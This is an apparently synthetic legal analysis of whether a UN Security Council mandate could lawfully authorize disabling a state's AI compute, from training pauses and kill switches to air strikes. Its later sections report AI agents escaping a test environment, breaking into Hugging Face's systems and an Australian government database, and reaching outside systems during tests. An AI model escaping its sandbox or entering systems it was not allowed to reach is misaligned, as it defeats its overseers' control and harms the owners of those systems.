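# UN Security Council authorization as a legal basis for disabling a state's AI compute

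## What would a Security Council mandate to disable AI compute add to what states can do alone?

The UN Security Council can order a state to do something it has not agreed to do, and can authorize other states to use force if that state refuses. Some researchers who want international limits on artificial intelligence have begun to mention the Council in connection with AI compute, meaning the specialized chips used to train and run advanced AI systems and the data centres that house and power them. The question is whether a Council decision could legally justify disabling compute in a country that will not switch it off. Disabling compute means any act that stops it from working, from a remote shutdown to demolition. A mandate is a Council decision that orders or authorizes named actors to do something that would otherwise be unlawful or optional. Its value depends on how much states could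 lawfully do without one.

Suppose a group of states agrees to cap the computation used to train any single AI model at 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic a chip performs). One of them then starts a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a data centre on its own territory. The other parties ask it to stop. The host state, meaning the state where the compute is located, replies that its data centres are its own affair and continues the run.

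The cap in this hypothetical case comes from a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. The cap is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025, took about four times as much compute by the paper's estimate, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that some thirty models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The offending run therefore looks, from outside, much like a commercial one, and differs in that it breaks a promise not to exceed the cap.

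The other states could try to stop it in a number of ways:

- They could refuse to renew the chips' licences, if the chips carry hardware locks that need periodic approval from abroad.
- They could shut the cluster down remotely, through a kill switch that someone built into the hardware beforehand.
- They could order a cloud company under their jurisdiction to close the developer's account, if the developer rents its compute.
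- They could cut the data centre's network connection or its power, from across the border or by a cyber operation.
- They could send inspectors to supervise the removal of the chips, which takes the host state's cooperation or at least its submission.
- They could destroy the chips or the building, by sabotage or from the air.

Licence locks and kill switches are mostly still proposals. Scher and colleagues mention both as options for parties who fear that others will withdraw from the treaty, but include neither in their own treaty text. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" for AI training that uses such devices, including the automatic shutdown of clusters that exceed a threshold, but concede that not all the mechanisms that depend on modified hardware are ready to deploy. Destroying a data centre, by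 contrast, requires no new technology. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, cite reports of 3 March 2026 that Iranian drones had hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. An analysis in Just Security stresses that those attacks took place during an international armed conflict, so much of the legal argument concerned which targets a belligerent may hit. The host state in the hypothetical case is not at war, so the first legal question is whether force may be used against it at all.

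### Why a state acting alone needs a justification

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter is an obstacle to striking a data centre or raiding it to seize its chips. It requires member states to refrain from the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence, or "in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations". The first of those purposes is to keep the peace by collective measures. A few lawyers have read the reference to territorial integrity and political independence as leaving room for a limited strike that takes no land and topples no government. The clause's wider wording counts against that reading, and even a precise strike whose aim most governments might privately support is still force on another state's territory.

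It is less certain whether cyber operations count as a use of force. *Scenario 03*, from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, considers an operation against a power grid that causes no physical damage or injuries. The centre's lawyers doubt that it would be a use of force under present law. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, on sabotage of a rival's AI effort, takes a similar view of the great majority of cyber operations, including many that disrupt or deny a service. Its hard case is Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, which many lawyers regard as a use of force, though no state has ever asserted that it was. Pausing a cluster remotely for a month would probably not count as a use of force. A kill switch that permanently ruins the chips is harder to classify, since the host state loses its hardware just as it would in a bombing,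 and lawyers are unlikely to agree about it.

An act that falls short of force may still breach the customary rule against intervention. Under this rule, a state may not coerce another over matters that the other is free to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Corn and Jensen (2023), in *"Attacking" Big Data*, count the rule among the constraints on any cyber sabotage of China's AI development. The host state would certainly invoke it. Having signed the cap would weaken its objection, because a state that has promised not to do something can hardly claim to be free to do it. But the other parties' right to complain of the breach does not by itself give them a right to disable the data centre.

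Some methods need less legal justification, and a state can often use them alone. When a government refuses an export licence or tells a domestic cloud company to drop a customer, it acts at home and on its own firms, much as it does under ordinary export controls. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo as unlawful intervention. Specific trade treaties may still prohibit such measures.

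Without Council authorization, a state has only a few legal justifications for disabling another state's compute when doing so would otherwise be unlawful. Disablement is lawful for as long as the host state consents to it. A state injured by another's breach may take countermeasures, which are proportionate breaches of its own, short of force, meant to bring the offender back into compliance. Self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter preserves, permits force "if an armed attack occurs".

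If the host state refuses consent and no attack has occurred that would justify self-defense, states acting alone have no obvious lawful basis for seizing or destroying its AI compute. Countermeasures might cover a temporary remote shutdown by another party, but they cannot cover an air strike. Seizure and destruction are the methods that still work when the chips contain no locks and the host state refuses access.

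### What the Council can do that no state can

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Any permanent member can veto a non-procedural decision by voting against it.

Article 24 of the Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and under Article 25 all members agree to carry out its decisions. An opinion article in The National (2026) says that the drafters, after the Second World War, took the right to resort to force away from individual states and gave it to the Council. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII (Articles 39 to 51). It must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats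 to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, an outline of the Council's practice, puts this finding before any enforcement measure. The Council can then impose measures without armed force under Article 41, such as sanctions or the cutting of communications. If it considers those inadequate, it can take military action under Article 42. Under Article 48 it decides whether all members or only some must carry out the measures.

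The main difference from self-defence is that the Council can act on a threat to the peace, which requires neither an armed attack nor a finding that the host state has broken any law. The Council can therefore act before harm occurs, as people worried about a dangerous training run want somebody to be able to do. Whether it could properly call a training run a threat to the peace is a separate question, but the category allows for prevention, for which the wording of Article 51 leaves very little room.

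A Council decision would also change other states' legal obligations. A neighbour that sells the host state electricity under a supply treaty would break the treaty if it cut the line on its own initiative. If the Council ordered the cut, the neighbour would have to make it, and under Article 103 its obligations under the Charter would prevail over those in any other international agreement. The same would hold for a government bound by a trade agreement to let chips or spare parts through. The host state would also come under a legal duty to stop. This matters most if it never signed the cap, because it would still be bound by its agreement, on joining the United Nations, to accept the Council's decisions. It could not object that the data centre is a domestic matter, because Article 2(7), which bars the United Nations from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction,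 makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

The legal gain from a mandate varies with the method. It adds rather little when the one country that controls the licences refuses them, though it could require every other supplier to refuse as well. For a strike, it may make an otherwise unlawful act lawful. A mandate does not provide the aircraft or kill switches needed to disable the compute, and a host state that has already ignored one promise may also ignore a Council order.

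### The appeal to the Council in the MIRI draft

The Council has discussed AI several times since 2023 without coming close to ordering that a state's AI compute be disabled. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who briefed it on 23 September 2026, while the United States and China were still divided over whether AI needs global guardrails at all. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, better evaluation systems, and common testing standards. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres went somewhat further in November, asking an open debate of the Council to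 work towards a multilateral framework with independent oversight. All of these proposals would depend on states agreeing, whereas a mandate to disable compute would apply when they do not agree.

The MIRI draft agreement proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with an Executive Council that initially consists of those two. Under Article XI, a party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, require the offender to relinquish AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that parties take "Protective Actions". The commentary compares this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose executive council can bring serious cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council, and suggests that the AI body could escalate its recommendations in the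 same way.

Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines Protective Actions as cyber sabotage, the interdiction or seizure of chip clusters, military action to disable or destroy hardware, and the physical disablement of facilities. A party may take them on credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in violation of the draft's rules. The actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies or when time is short, a party should first try other approaches, and the draft lists four: trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The parallel Article XII on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for the same ban, lists the same four.

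However, Article XII relies for its legal basis on self-defence rather than on the Security Council. It cites Article 51 and claims that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. This is hard to reconcile with Article 51's words "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act before an attack that is plainly imminent, but a training run is at most the making of something that might later do harm, and the host state's own people would be among the victims. The case for the draft is that the first attack involving superintelligence might leave no chance to respond, so a right of self-defence that begins only with the attack would be worthless. That is a serious argument for changing the law or for giving somebody the power to act early, but a weak argument that each state already has that power.

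In its commentary on Article XII, MIRI treats protective action by states as a reality "regardless of precedent" and cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as one case in which international law has codified the idea. Its summary also gives Chapter VII as an example of explicitly legal military action. The citation doesn't adequately support the draft. Chapter VII recognizes a right of states to defend themselves in Article 51, but the power that the commentary describes, to take military or non-military measures for the sake of international peace, belongs to the Security Council. Under Article 53, even regional organizations need the Council's authorization to take enforcement action. The Charter is, if anything, a precedent for putting preventive force under collective control.

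The commentary's historical examples also mix authorized and unauthorized actions. UNSCOM, the UN commission that supervised the disarmament of Iraq in the 1990s, worked under a Council decision. The Council had not authorized the Stuxnet cyberattack or the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The examples show that states sometimes disable each other's dangerous technology, but they are much weaker evidence that a state may lawfully do so whenever it judges the danger great enough.

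A better argument applies, at least among the draft's parties. In paragraph 8 of Article XII, they agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as an act of aggression or a justification for force. One could read this as a signatory host state's advance consent to having its compute disabled. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent in advance to force that it opposes when it is used, and Article 103 of the UN Charter makes it hard for any treaty to loosen the ban on force in Article 2(4). The clause also can't supply the consent of states that never signed, though the draft expressly covers them too.

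Article 51 of the UN Charter also requires a state acting in self-defence to report to the Security Council immediately, and the state's right to act lasts only until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. Under Article XII, the acting party must issue a public statement as soon as security permits, and the draft's own Executive Council reviews the action. The draft does not provide for a report to the Security Council or specify what happens if the Security Council rejects the appeal.

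In the hypothetical case, the other parties would impose their sanctions and visa bans and take the matter to the Security Council. If the Council adopted a mandate, they could act on it and would not need Article XII as a justification. If it refused or failed to decide, Article XII would still let them act on a claim of self-defence, even though the data centre had not been used to attack anyone.

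## Could developing advanced AI count as a threat to the peace?

If the other parties took the hypothetical training run to the Security Council, it would first have to decide whether the run was a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39. The Charter defines none of these terms. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, a few delegations wanted a list of acts that would automatically count as aggression, but the majority preferred to leave the judgement to the Council. The General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression in 1974, but the Council is free to disregard it.

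In practice, a breach of the peace has meant fighting between states. The Council found one when North Korea invaded the South in 1950 and when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. It has rarely used the word "aggression". A state that trains a large model on its own territory has not attacked anyone, so a mandate would have to rest on a threat to the peace.

The Council can impose measures under Articles 41 and 42 only after making one of the three findings in Article 39. The International Court of Justice held in its 1971 Namibia opinion that Article 25 can also make Council decisions outside Chapter VII binding. But the exception to domestic jurisdiction in Article 2(7) covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so the host state could argue against any other decision on the ground that its data centres are a domestic matter.

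The Council does not always state its finding of a threat to the peace. Resolution 1737, which imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, cited Article 41 and expressed concern about proliferation but did not explicitly call the programme a threat to the peace. Many lawyers treat the finding as implied, so Council members can negotiate the wording if there are enough votes to act.

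### How the Council stretched the term

The drafters of the Charter were thinking mainly of armies. The Council moved well beyond that after the Cold War, starting with a summit of its members' leaders on 31 January 1992. In a presidential statement, which needs the agreement of all fifteen members but imposed no duties, the leaders called the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security. They also named economic, social, humanitarian and ecological sources of instability as threats.

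After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted resolution 1373, which treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace and required every state to freeze terrorists' funds and make financing terrorism a crime. Resolution 1540 (2004) treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat too, and required every state to pass laws keeping them out of the hands of non-state actors. Both resolutions address a category of conduct rather than a particular country, and their duties apply to all members indefinitely. Somebody drafting a resolution on AI compute would probably start from resolution 1540, since it deals with dangerous technology before anyone has used it.

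The Security Council has ordered less in cases further removed from weapons and violence. In Resolution 2177 of September 2014, it determined that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, even though the threat did not come from a government or a deliberate act. However, it did not invoke Chapter VII, and mainly urged states to send help and lift travel restrictions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it used weaker wording from the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement, calling the outbreak "likely to endanger" peace and security.

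The Council could not agree on climate change. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution from Ireland and Niger that asked the Council to take climate-related risks into account in its work on preventing conflict. The draft contained no sanctions and did not invoke Chapter VII. Twelve members voted for it, India joined Russia in voting against, and China abstained. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, objected that the draft would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one, and India wanted the subject kept in the UN climate negotiations. Similar objections could defeat an order about AI compute, which would demand more of states than the climate draft did.

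### The Tadić decision

The best-known judicial reading of Article 39 comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with war crimes before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Tadić argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal, but its Appeals Chamber rejected the argument on 2 October 1995. The judges held that the Council has "a very wide discretion" under Article 39 and that a threat to the peace is more of a political concept than aggression is. They also held that this discretion is limited, and that a finding must at the very least stay within the Purposes and Principles of the Charter.

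The judges did not need to define those limits, because there was a war in the former Yugoslavia. They held only that a war inside one state could count as a threat to the peace, relying on the Council's settled practice and the common understanding of UN members.

Article 41 mentions breaking off economic relations, communications and diplomatic ties, but not courts. The Appeals Chamber treated the listed measures as examples, so the Council may choose others as long as they do not involve armed force. An order to stop a training run would therefore not fail merely because Article 41 does not list it.

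The useful part of the decision for AI is its method. If practice and common understanding can bring a new kind of situation under Article 39, what the Council's members have done and said about AI matters a good deal.

### What members have said about AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, under a British presidency. Secretary-General Guterres, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed it. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China's delegate did not want AI to become a "runaway horse", and the US delegate opposed using it for censorship or repression. Russia's deputy ambassador questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI and wanted specialized bodies to take their time considering it.

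The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024, and Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, chaired it. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists it along with informal gatherings, including one on AI and hate speech that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organized in December 2023. In his speech, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British delegate, Kariuki, thanked two scientists, Professors LeCun and Li, for their briefings. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that AI was not a cake for a small group of people and objected to "discriminatory barriers", according to Zhang's China Daily article *AI is not a cake for a small group of people* (2024).

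By the third meeting, held on 24 September 2025 under South Korea's presidency, the American position had hardened. The briefers were Guterres, Yejin Choi of Stanford University and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warned of concentration of power, malicious use and loss of human control. The American delegate said his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, and he counted "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. China's vice foreign minister wanted consensus on global governance, and Russia's delegate spoke about growth, jobs and the digital divide. The president of Poland wanted the Council to lead in writing and enforcing rules, but he was referring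 to AI in armed conflict, not to how companies train models.

That December, four Council members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and international peace and security. The statement is not an act of the Council, and the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that it takes no position on AI governance. The center attributes the statement's careful language to divisions over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

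The Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 came closest to addressing a dangerous training run. Citing Security Council Report, Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France convened it, and Bengio briefed again, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. France argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Joris de Mooij observes in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) that this reasoning would bring the technology within the Council's purview. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary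 Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, asked for rigorous testing of frontier models and for governments to be able to see what the companies are doing, but he did not ask for enforcement.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that rapid progress was "not a reason to pause its further development". According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, Fu Cong accused major powers of seeking digital hegemony and said AI should not become a game for rich countries. He also called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Russia's mission objected to the forum, according to the Russian-language news report *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (РАПСИ, 2026). It argued that Western states predominate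 in the Council and may use it to impose a self-interested approach to AI at the expense of specialized bodies open to everyone. Russia had made a similar argument about climate.

Members have moved no closer to agreement since October 2026. At an open debate on conflict resolution and technological change, which Latvia convened on 24 November, Guterres warned of an "uncontrolled race" over AI driven by commerce and geopolitical rivalry, as Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reports. India's ambassador, concerned about terrorists and other non-state actors, told members that misuse of AI in armed conflict could seriously threaten international peace and security, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). The next day a General Assembly committee considered a draft on the UN's role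 in discussing non-military AI. Although the draft did not involve compulsion, the committee approved it by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

None of these meetings produced a resolution on AI or a finding under Article 39. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes AI's implications for determining threats to the peace as "underdeveloped" and recommends that the Council clarify them. It also concludes that the permanent members lack the consensus to create even a dedicated AI body. Under the Tadić judges' method, then, there is little settled practice to rely on, though several members have accepted that AI belongs on the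 agenda. Kratsios's speeches at the meetings cannot fairly be counted as support for a finding.

### A training run above the limit

If the draft resolution against the host state relied only on the 10²⁵ FLOP run, Resolution 1540 would help, because in it the Council treated the spread of weapons as a threat before anyone had used them. France's argument about dual-use expertise connects that precedent to AI. If there were good reason to expect the finished model to help amateurs make a pathogen, members could describe the run as a proliferation risk, in terms they have already accepted. Bengio's warning about loss of control would offer a second argument, since an AI system that escaped its developer would not stay in the host state.

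But a count of arithmetic operations is a poor measure of danger. Some thirty models had passed the same figure by 2025, on the estimate MIRI cites, and the Council found no threat in any of them. Resolution 1540 also built on existing treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whereas no treaty in force caps training. Russia could object on more general grounds. In a Council debate on maritime security, Nebenzia said that technical progress is not in itself a threat to international peace and becomes one only in the wrong hands, according to mosregtoday.ru's *Небензя*, which relays the Russian agency TASS.

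Permanent members with larger clusters of their own would find it hard to condemn another state's cluster, but that difficulty is more political than legal. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, yet they have repeatedly sanctioned North Korea for building them. They agreed that the weapons themselves were dangerous, and they have no such shared view of advanced AI. If the only fact before the Council were that a state was carrying out a training run, finding a threat to the peace might fall within the Council's discretion, but doubtful members would have very little reason to vote for the draft resolution.

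### The Australian Medicare case

An actual intrusion is easier to describe as a threat. On 23 September 2026, while the Council was meeting on AI, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed to journalists in New York that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government website in June. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on its own, such as logging in to other computers. The agent reached public and non-public files, according to The Indian Express article *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. De Mooij describes the target as a government health statistics database.

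There have been similar incidents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stanciuc reports that the company's forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions over five days. Anthropic has reported four cases of its own models reaching real outside systems during similar tests. Bengio told the Council that such acts would be crimes if a human had committed them. The Council has long treated private violence as a threat to the peace, so the agent's having been built by a company rather than a government does not prevent such a finding. Article 39 also does not require intent to harm, as the Ebola finding shows.

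The Australian case by itself falls well short of a threat to the peace. Intelligence services routinely read each other's files, and the Council does not treat this as such a threat. Albanese disclosed access to files, not deaths or a disabled hospital, and he did so at a press conference rather than in a complaint to the Council. OpenAI is an American company subject to American courts and regulators, and a threat is harder to find when the home state can deal with the culprit itself. Delangue also gave the Council a reassuring account of the attack on Hugging Face, saying that his company had defended itself with AI.

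Disabling compute might also be a poor response to this kind of incident. The chips that ran an intruding agent may be in a different country from the company that trained it, and copies of the agent may be running elsewhere. An intrusion would be much more serious if it were repeated, shut down a power grid, and came from a cluster that the host state knew about and left running.

The United States and China seem to accept that some AI incidents could become grave. Before the Trump–Xi meeting of September 2026, they discussed a system for notifying each other of incidents that rise to a national security level, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Such a system would let each government decide for itself which incidents are grave, without asking the Security Council to find a threat to the peace.

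### An open refusal of inspection

The Council has previously treated failure to do what it asked as a threat to the peace. In January 1992, in resolution 731, it urged Libya to respond to requests from the United States, Britain and France over the bombing of two airliners. On 31 March, in resolution 748, it determined that Libya's failure to show by concrete actions that it had renounced terrorism, and in particular its failure to respond fully to those requests, was itself a threat to international peace and security, and it imposed sanctions. In 1999 it took the same approach to the Taliban, who had ignored its demands, including a demand to stop sheltering terrorists.

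Under this approach to AI compute, the Council would ask the host state to admit inspectors, give it time to comply, and treat a refusal as the threat to the peace. This would help a hesitant majority because members would not have to agree on how dangerous a given amount of computation is, and the host state could still resolve the matter by admitting inspectors at any time before the Council acted.

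The weakness in the comparison with Libya is that the Council's demand there followed the bombing of two airliners, which killed 440 people. A state that has never joined a cap on AI training has no existing duty to let anybody into its data centres, and it has ordinary reasons to refuse, including trade secrets and military work on the same machines. The United States would probably refuse as well. An inspection demand that followed no incident would look like a way to manufacture a threat, and members who care about sovereignty would say so.

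For that reason, the Libyan precedent would be most useful after an incident like the Australian one but more serious. The Council could ask the host state to explain how the agent got out and to let inspectors see the cluster. If the state refused, real harm would go unexplained. In the hypothetical case there has been no harm yet, so the other parties would be relying on the host state's broken promise and its refusal to admit inspectors. That is a stronger basis than the training run alone, but still weak compared with the case against Libya.

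### What evidence the Council would need

No rule fixes a standard of proof for Article 39, and the Council has been careless about facts. On 11 March 2004, hours after bombs killed commuters in Madrid, it unanimously adopted resolution 1530, which called the attack a threat to peace and security and blamed it on the Basque group ETA. Jihadists had carried out the attack, but Spain's government had pressed for ETA to be named, and the other members took its word. This error is more likely with AI incidents, because the owner of an intruding agent may be hard to identify and governments will have an interest in accusing rivals. The Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council was built to respond to identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and that its existing bodies struggle to attribute responsibility where AI is involved.

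Before finding that a training run threatens the peace, a careful Council would want to know that the run exists and roughly how large it is. Chip purchases, power use and satellite images could suggest the size of the cluster, but not whether it is training one model or serving millions of customers. The Council would also want grounds for thinking that the resulting model could do serious harm in other countries. This is the hardest part to establish because the model does not exist until training ends, so tests of an earlier model from the same developer would be the best substitute. Finally, the Council would want to know whether the host state controls the developer, and whether anyone has asked it to stop.

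The evidence must also come from a source that the host state's allies will believe. Neither Washington nor Beijing would find the other's intelligence persuasive. The Center on International Cooperation's list of gaps begins with the lack of structured access to technical expertise. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 and Bengio co-chairs, could supply some of that expertise, and it has already published an account of the Hugging Face attack. In that case, however, OpenAI has acknowledged its agents' part and the victim kept a forensic record. A government that is hiding a training run will provide neither an admission nor a record. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that states which do not trust each other need agreements they can verify, and that the software and hardware tools for this were still being developed, according to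 the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

Article 34 of the Charter lets the Council investigate any situation that might lead to international friction before it decides whether there is a threat. Investigators could interview engineers who have left the country and ask chip makers for sales records. In the hypothetical case, though, the best evidence is inside a building that the host state has closed, so the Council would probably have to request access before making any finding.

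## What could the Council order, from a halt in training to the destruction of chips?

If the Council finds that the host state's training run, together with its refusal to admit inspectors, threatens the peace, Chapter VII allows a provisional halt under Article 40, non-forcible measures under Article 41, and force under Article 42. The Council can authorize force without trying the milder measures first, because Article 42 applies where it considers that non-forcible measures "would be inadequate" as well as where they have already failed. It could therefore skip sanctions if its members thought them too slow to stop a training run.

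### Ordering a pause

Article 40 provides for provisional measures to keep a situation from getting worse while the Council decides what else to do. These measures do not affect the parties' rights or claims, so a host state that paused a training run would not be conceding that the run was dangerous. A government worried about losing face may therefore find a pause easier to accept than a punishment.

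The closest model for an order to halt training is the Council's demand that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or the core of a bomb. Iran had voluntarily stopped enriching, but in August 2005 it restarted related work at its Isfahan plant. On 31 July 2006, in resolution 1696, the Council invoked Article 40 "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency. It demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment, including research, under the agency's verification. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006), the vote was 14 to 1, with Qatar against, and Iran had a month to comply or face possible sanctions. Iran replied that its programme was peaceful and threatened nobody, and a state hosting a data centre would make roughly the same argument.

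Reed (2006), in *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, concedes that Iran had been right on the law before the resolution. The IAEA had no power to require Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy. She argues that the Security Council's demand overrode both points, because Article 25 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions. A host state that never signed the training cap would be in much the same position as Iran.

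Reed also treats the adoption of resolution 1696 as a finding of a threat to the peace. The Council wrote only that it was concerned by the proliferation risks of Iran's programme, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 40 requires a formal finding first. It would be safer to include one in a resolution on AI compute. Article 40 also lets the Council "call upon" the parties, but in many resolutions those words introduce a request. In resolution 1696 the Council used "demands" and "mandatory" to make clear that Iran was bound.

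The timetable the Council set for Iran would be too slow to stop a training run. Iran had a month to comply and ignored the deadline, and the Council did not adopt sanctions until 23 December. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, so a host state with such a cluster could finish a run of that size before the deadline. A state must keep enriching to get more enriched uranium, but once a model is trained, the state can copy its weights and use them elsewhere. An order to pause training would therefore need a deadline of days and a ban on moving the weights.

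### Measures without armed force

If the host state kept training, the Council could use Article 41. The article's examples include cutting economic relations, transport and "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Although the text dates from 1945, "other means of communication" plainly includes the internet. In October 2001 the experts who monitored sanctions on UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement, raised the possibility of cutting its internet connections.

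The Council could therefore clearly order states to cut the host state's data links, but this might not stop the run. Once the training data are on site, engineers in the building can continue without an outside connection. Cutting the links would be a greater obstacle to a developer who operates the cluster from abroad, and would make it harder to send the finished weights out of the country. If the host state imports its electricity, cutting that supply would be more effective, and the Council could order it as an interruption of economic relations.

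Remote shutdown fits the wording of Article 41 less well. A chip vendor that refuses to renew a licence is withholding a service, much like an exporter who stops deliveries, but one that triggers a kill switch is interfering with equipment on another state's territory, which the article's list of measures does not describe. The judges in Tadić held that the list is not exhaustive, so the test is whether the measure involves armed force. A command that halts the chips but lets the vendor restart them later probably does not, so the Council could order it under Article 41.

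De Souza Dias (2021) takes a similarly broad view of the Council's options in response to cyber threats in *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute. She mentions emergency shutdown systems among the technical measures that states and companies already use, but those systems normally belong to the operator of the equipment. Giving a foreign vendor control over them would be a much larger step, and the host state would object more strongly.

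The Council can also order the host state to dismantle its own cluster or hand over the chips to inspectors. It does not need Article 42 for this, even if the chips are destroyed, because no one uses force against a government that complies. Iraq's disarmament began with an order of this kind.

### Seizing chips before they arrive

The Council already has wording for disabling prohibited goods. Resolution 1874, adopted unanimously in June 2009 after North Korea's second nuclear test, authorized and required all states to "seize and dispose of" items that the Council's sanctions banned. That December, Thai authorities seized about 35 tonnes of North Korean arms from a cargo plane that had stopped in Bangkok to refuel.

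The Council used the formula against Iran a year later, in resolution 1929. The vote was 12 to 2, with Brazil and Turkey against and Lebanon abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010). This time the Council gave examples of disposal, including "destruction, rendering inoperable, storage". Customs officers could apply the same wording to a shipment of AI chips.

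Both resolutions let states seize shipments found in their own ports, but neither allowed them to enter North Korea or Iran and destroy what was already there. Even on the high seas, the Council asked states to inspect suspect North Korean ships only with the consent of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. A flag state that refused had to direct the ship to a port for inspection. For sites inside Iran, the Council relied on orders to Iran itself, such as the ban in resolution 1929 on building new enrichment facilities.

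In the hypothetical case, this model would block replacement chips and keep the cluster from growing, but the run could continue on the chips already installed, perhaps to completion. The model also wouldn't cover a developer who rents machines in a third country, because no goods cross the border for customs to seize. The Council would have to ban such rentals explicitly.

### When sabotage needs authority to use force

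A raid or air strike on a data centre clearly needs authorization under Article 42, as does a naval blockade, which the article names. Cyber sabotage is harder to classify, because Article 41 excludes "armed force" without defining the term, and states disagree about when a cyber operation counts as force.

The United States considers that cyber activities causing death, injury or significant destruction would likely be a use of force, a position State Department legal adviser Harold Koh set out in 2012 (Congressional Research Service 2024). Malware that overheated thousands of chips until they failed would probably meet that test. Australia compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of conventional force and includes damage to the functioning of infrastructure, according to CCDCOE's *Use of force*. Italy does not rule out treating the interruption of essential services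 as force, even without physical damage. Under the Australian and Italian views, a long shutdown might also be a use of force, at least if the AI cluster also ran hospital or payment systems.

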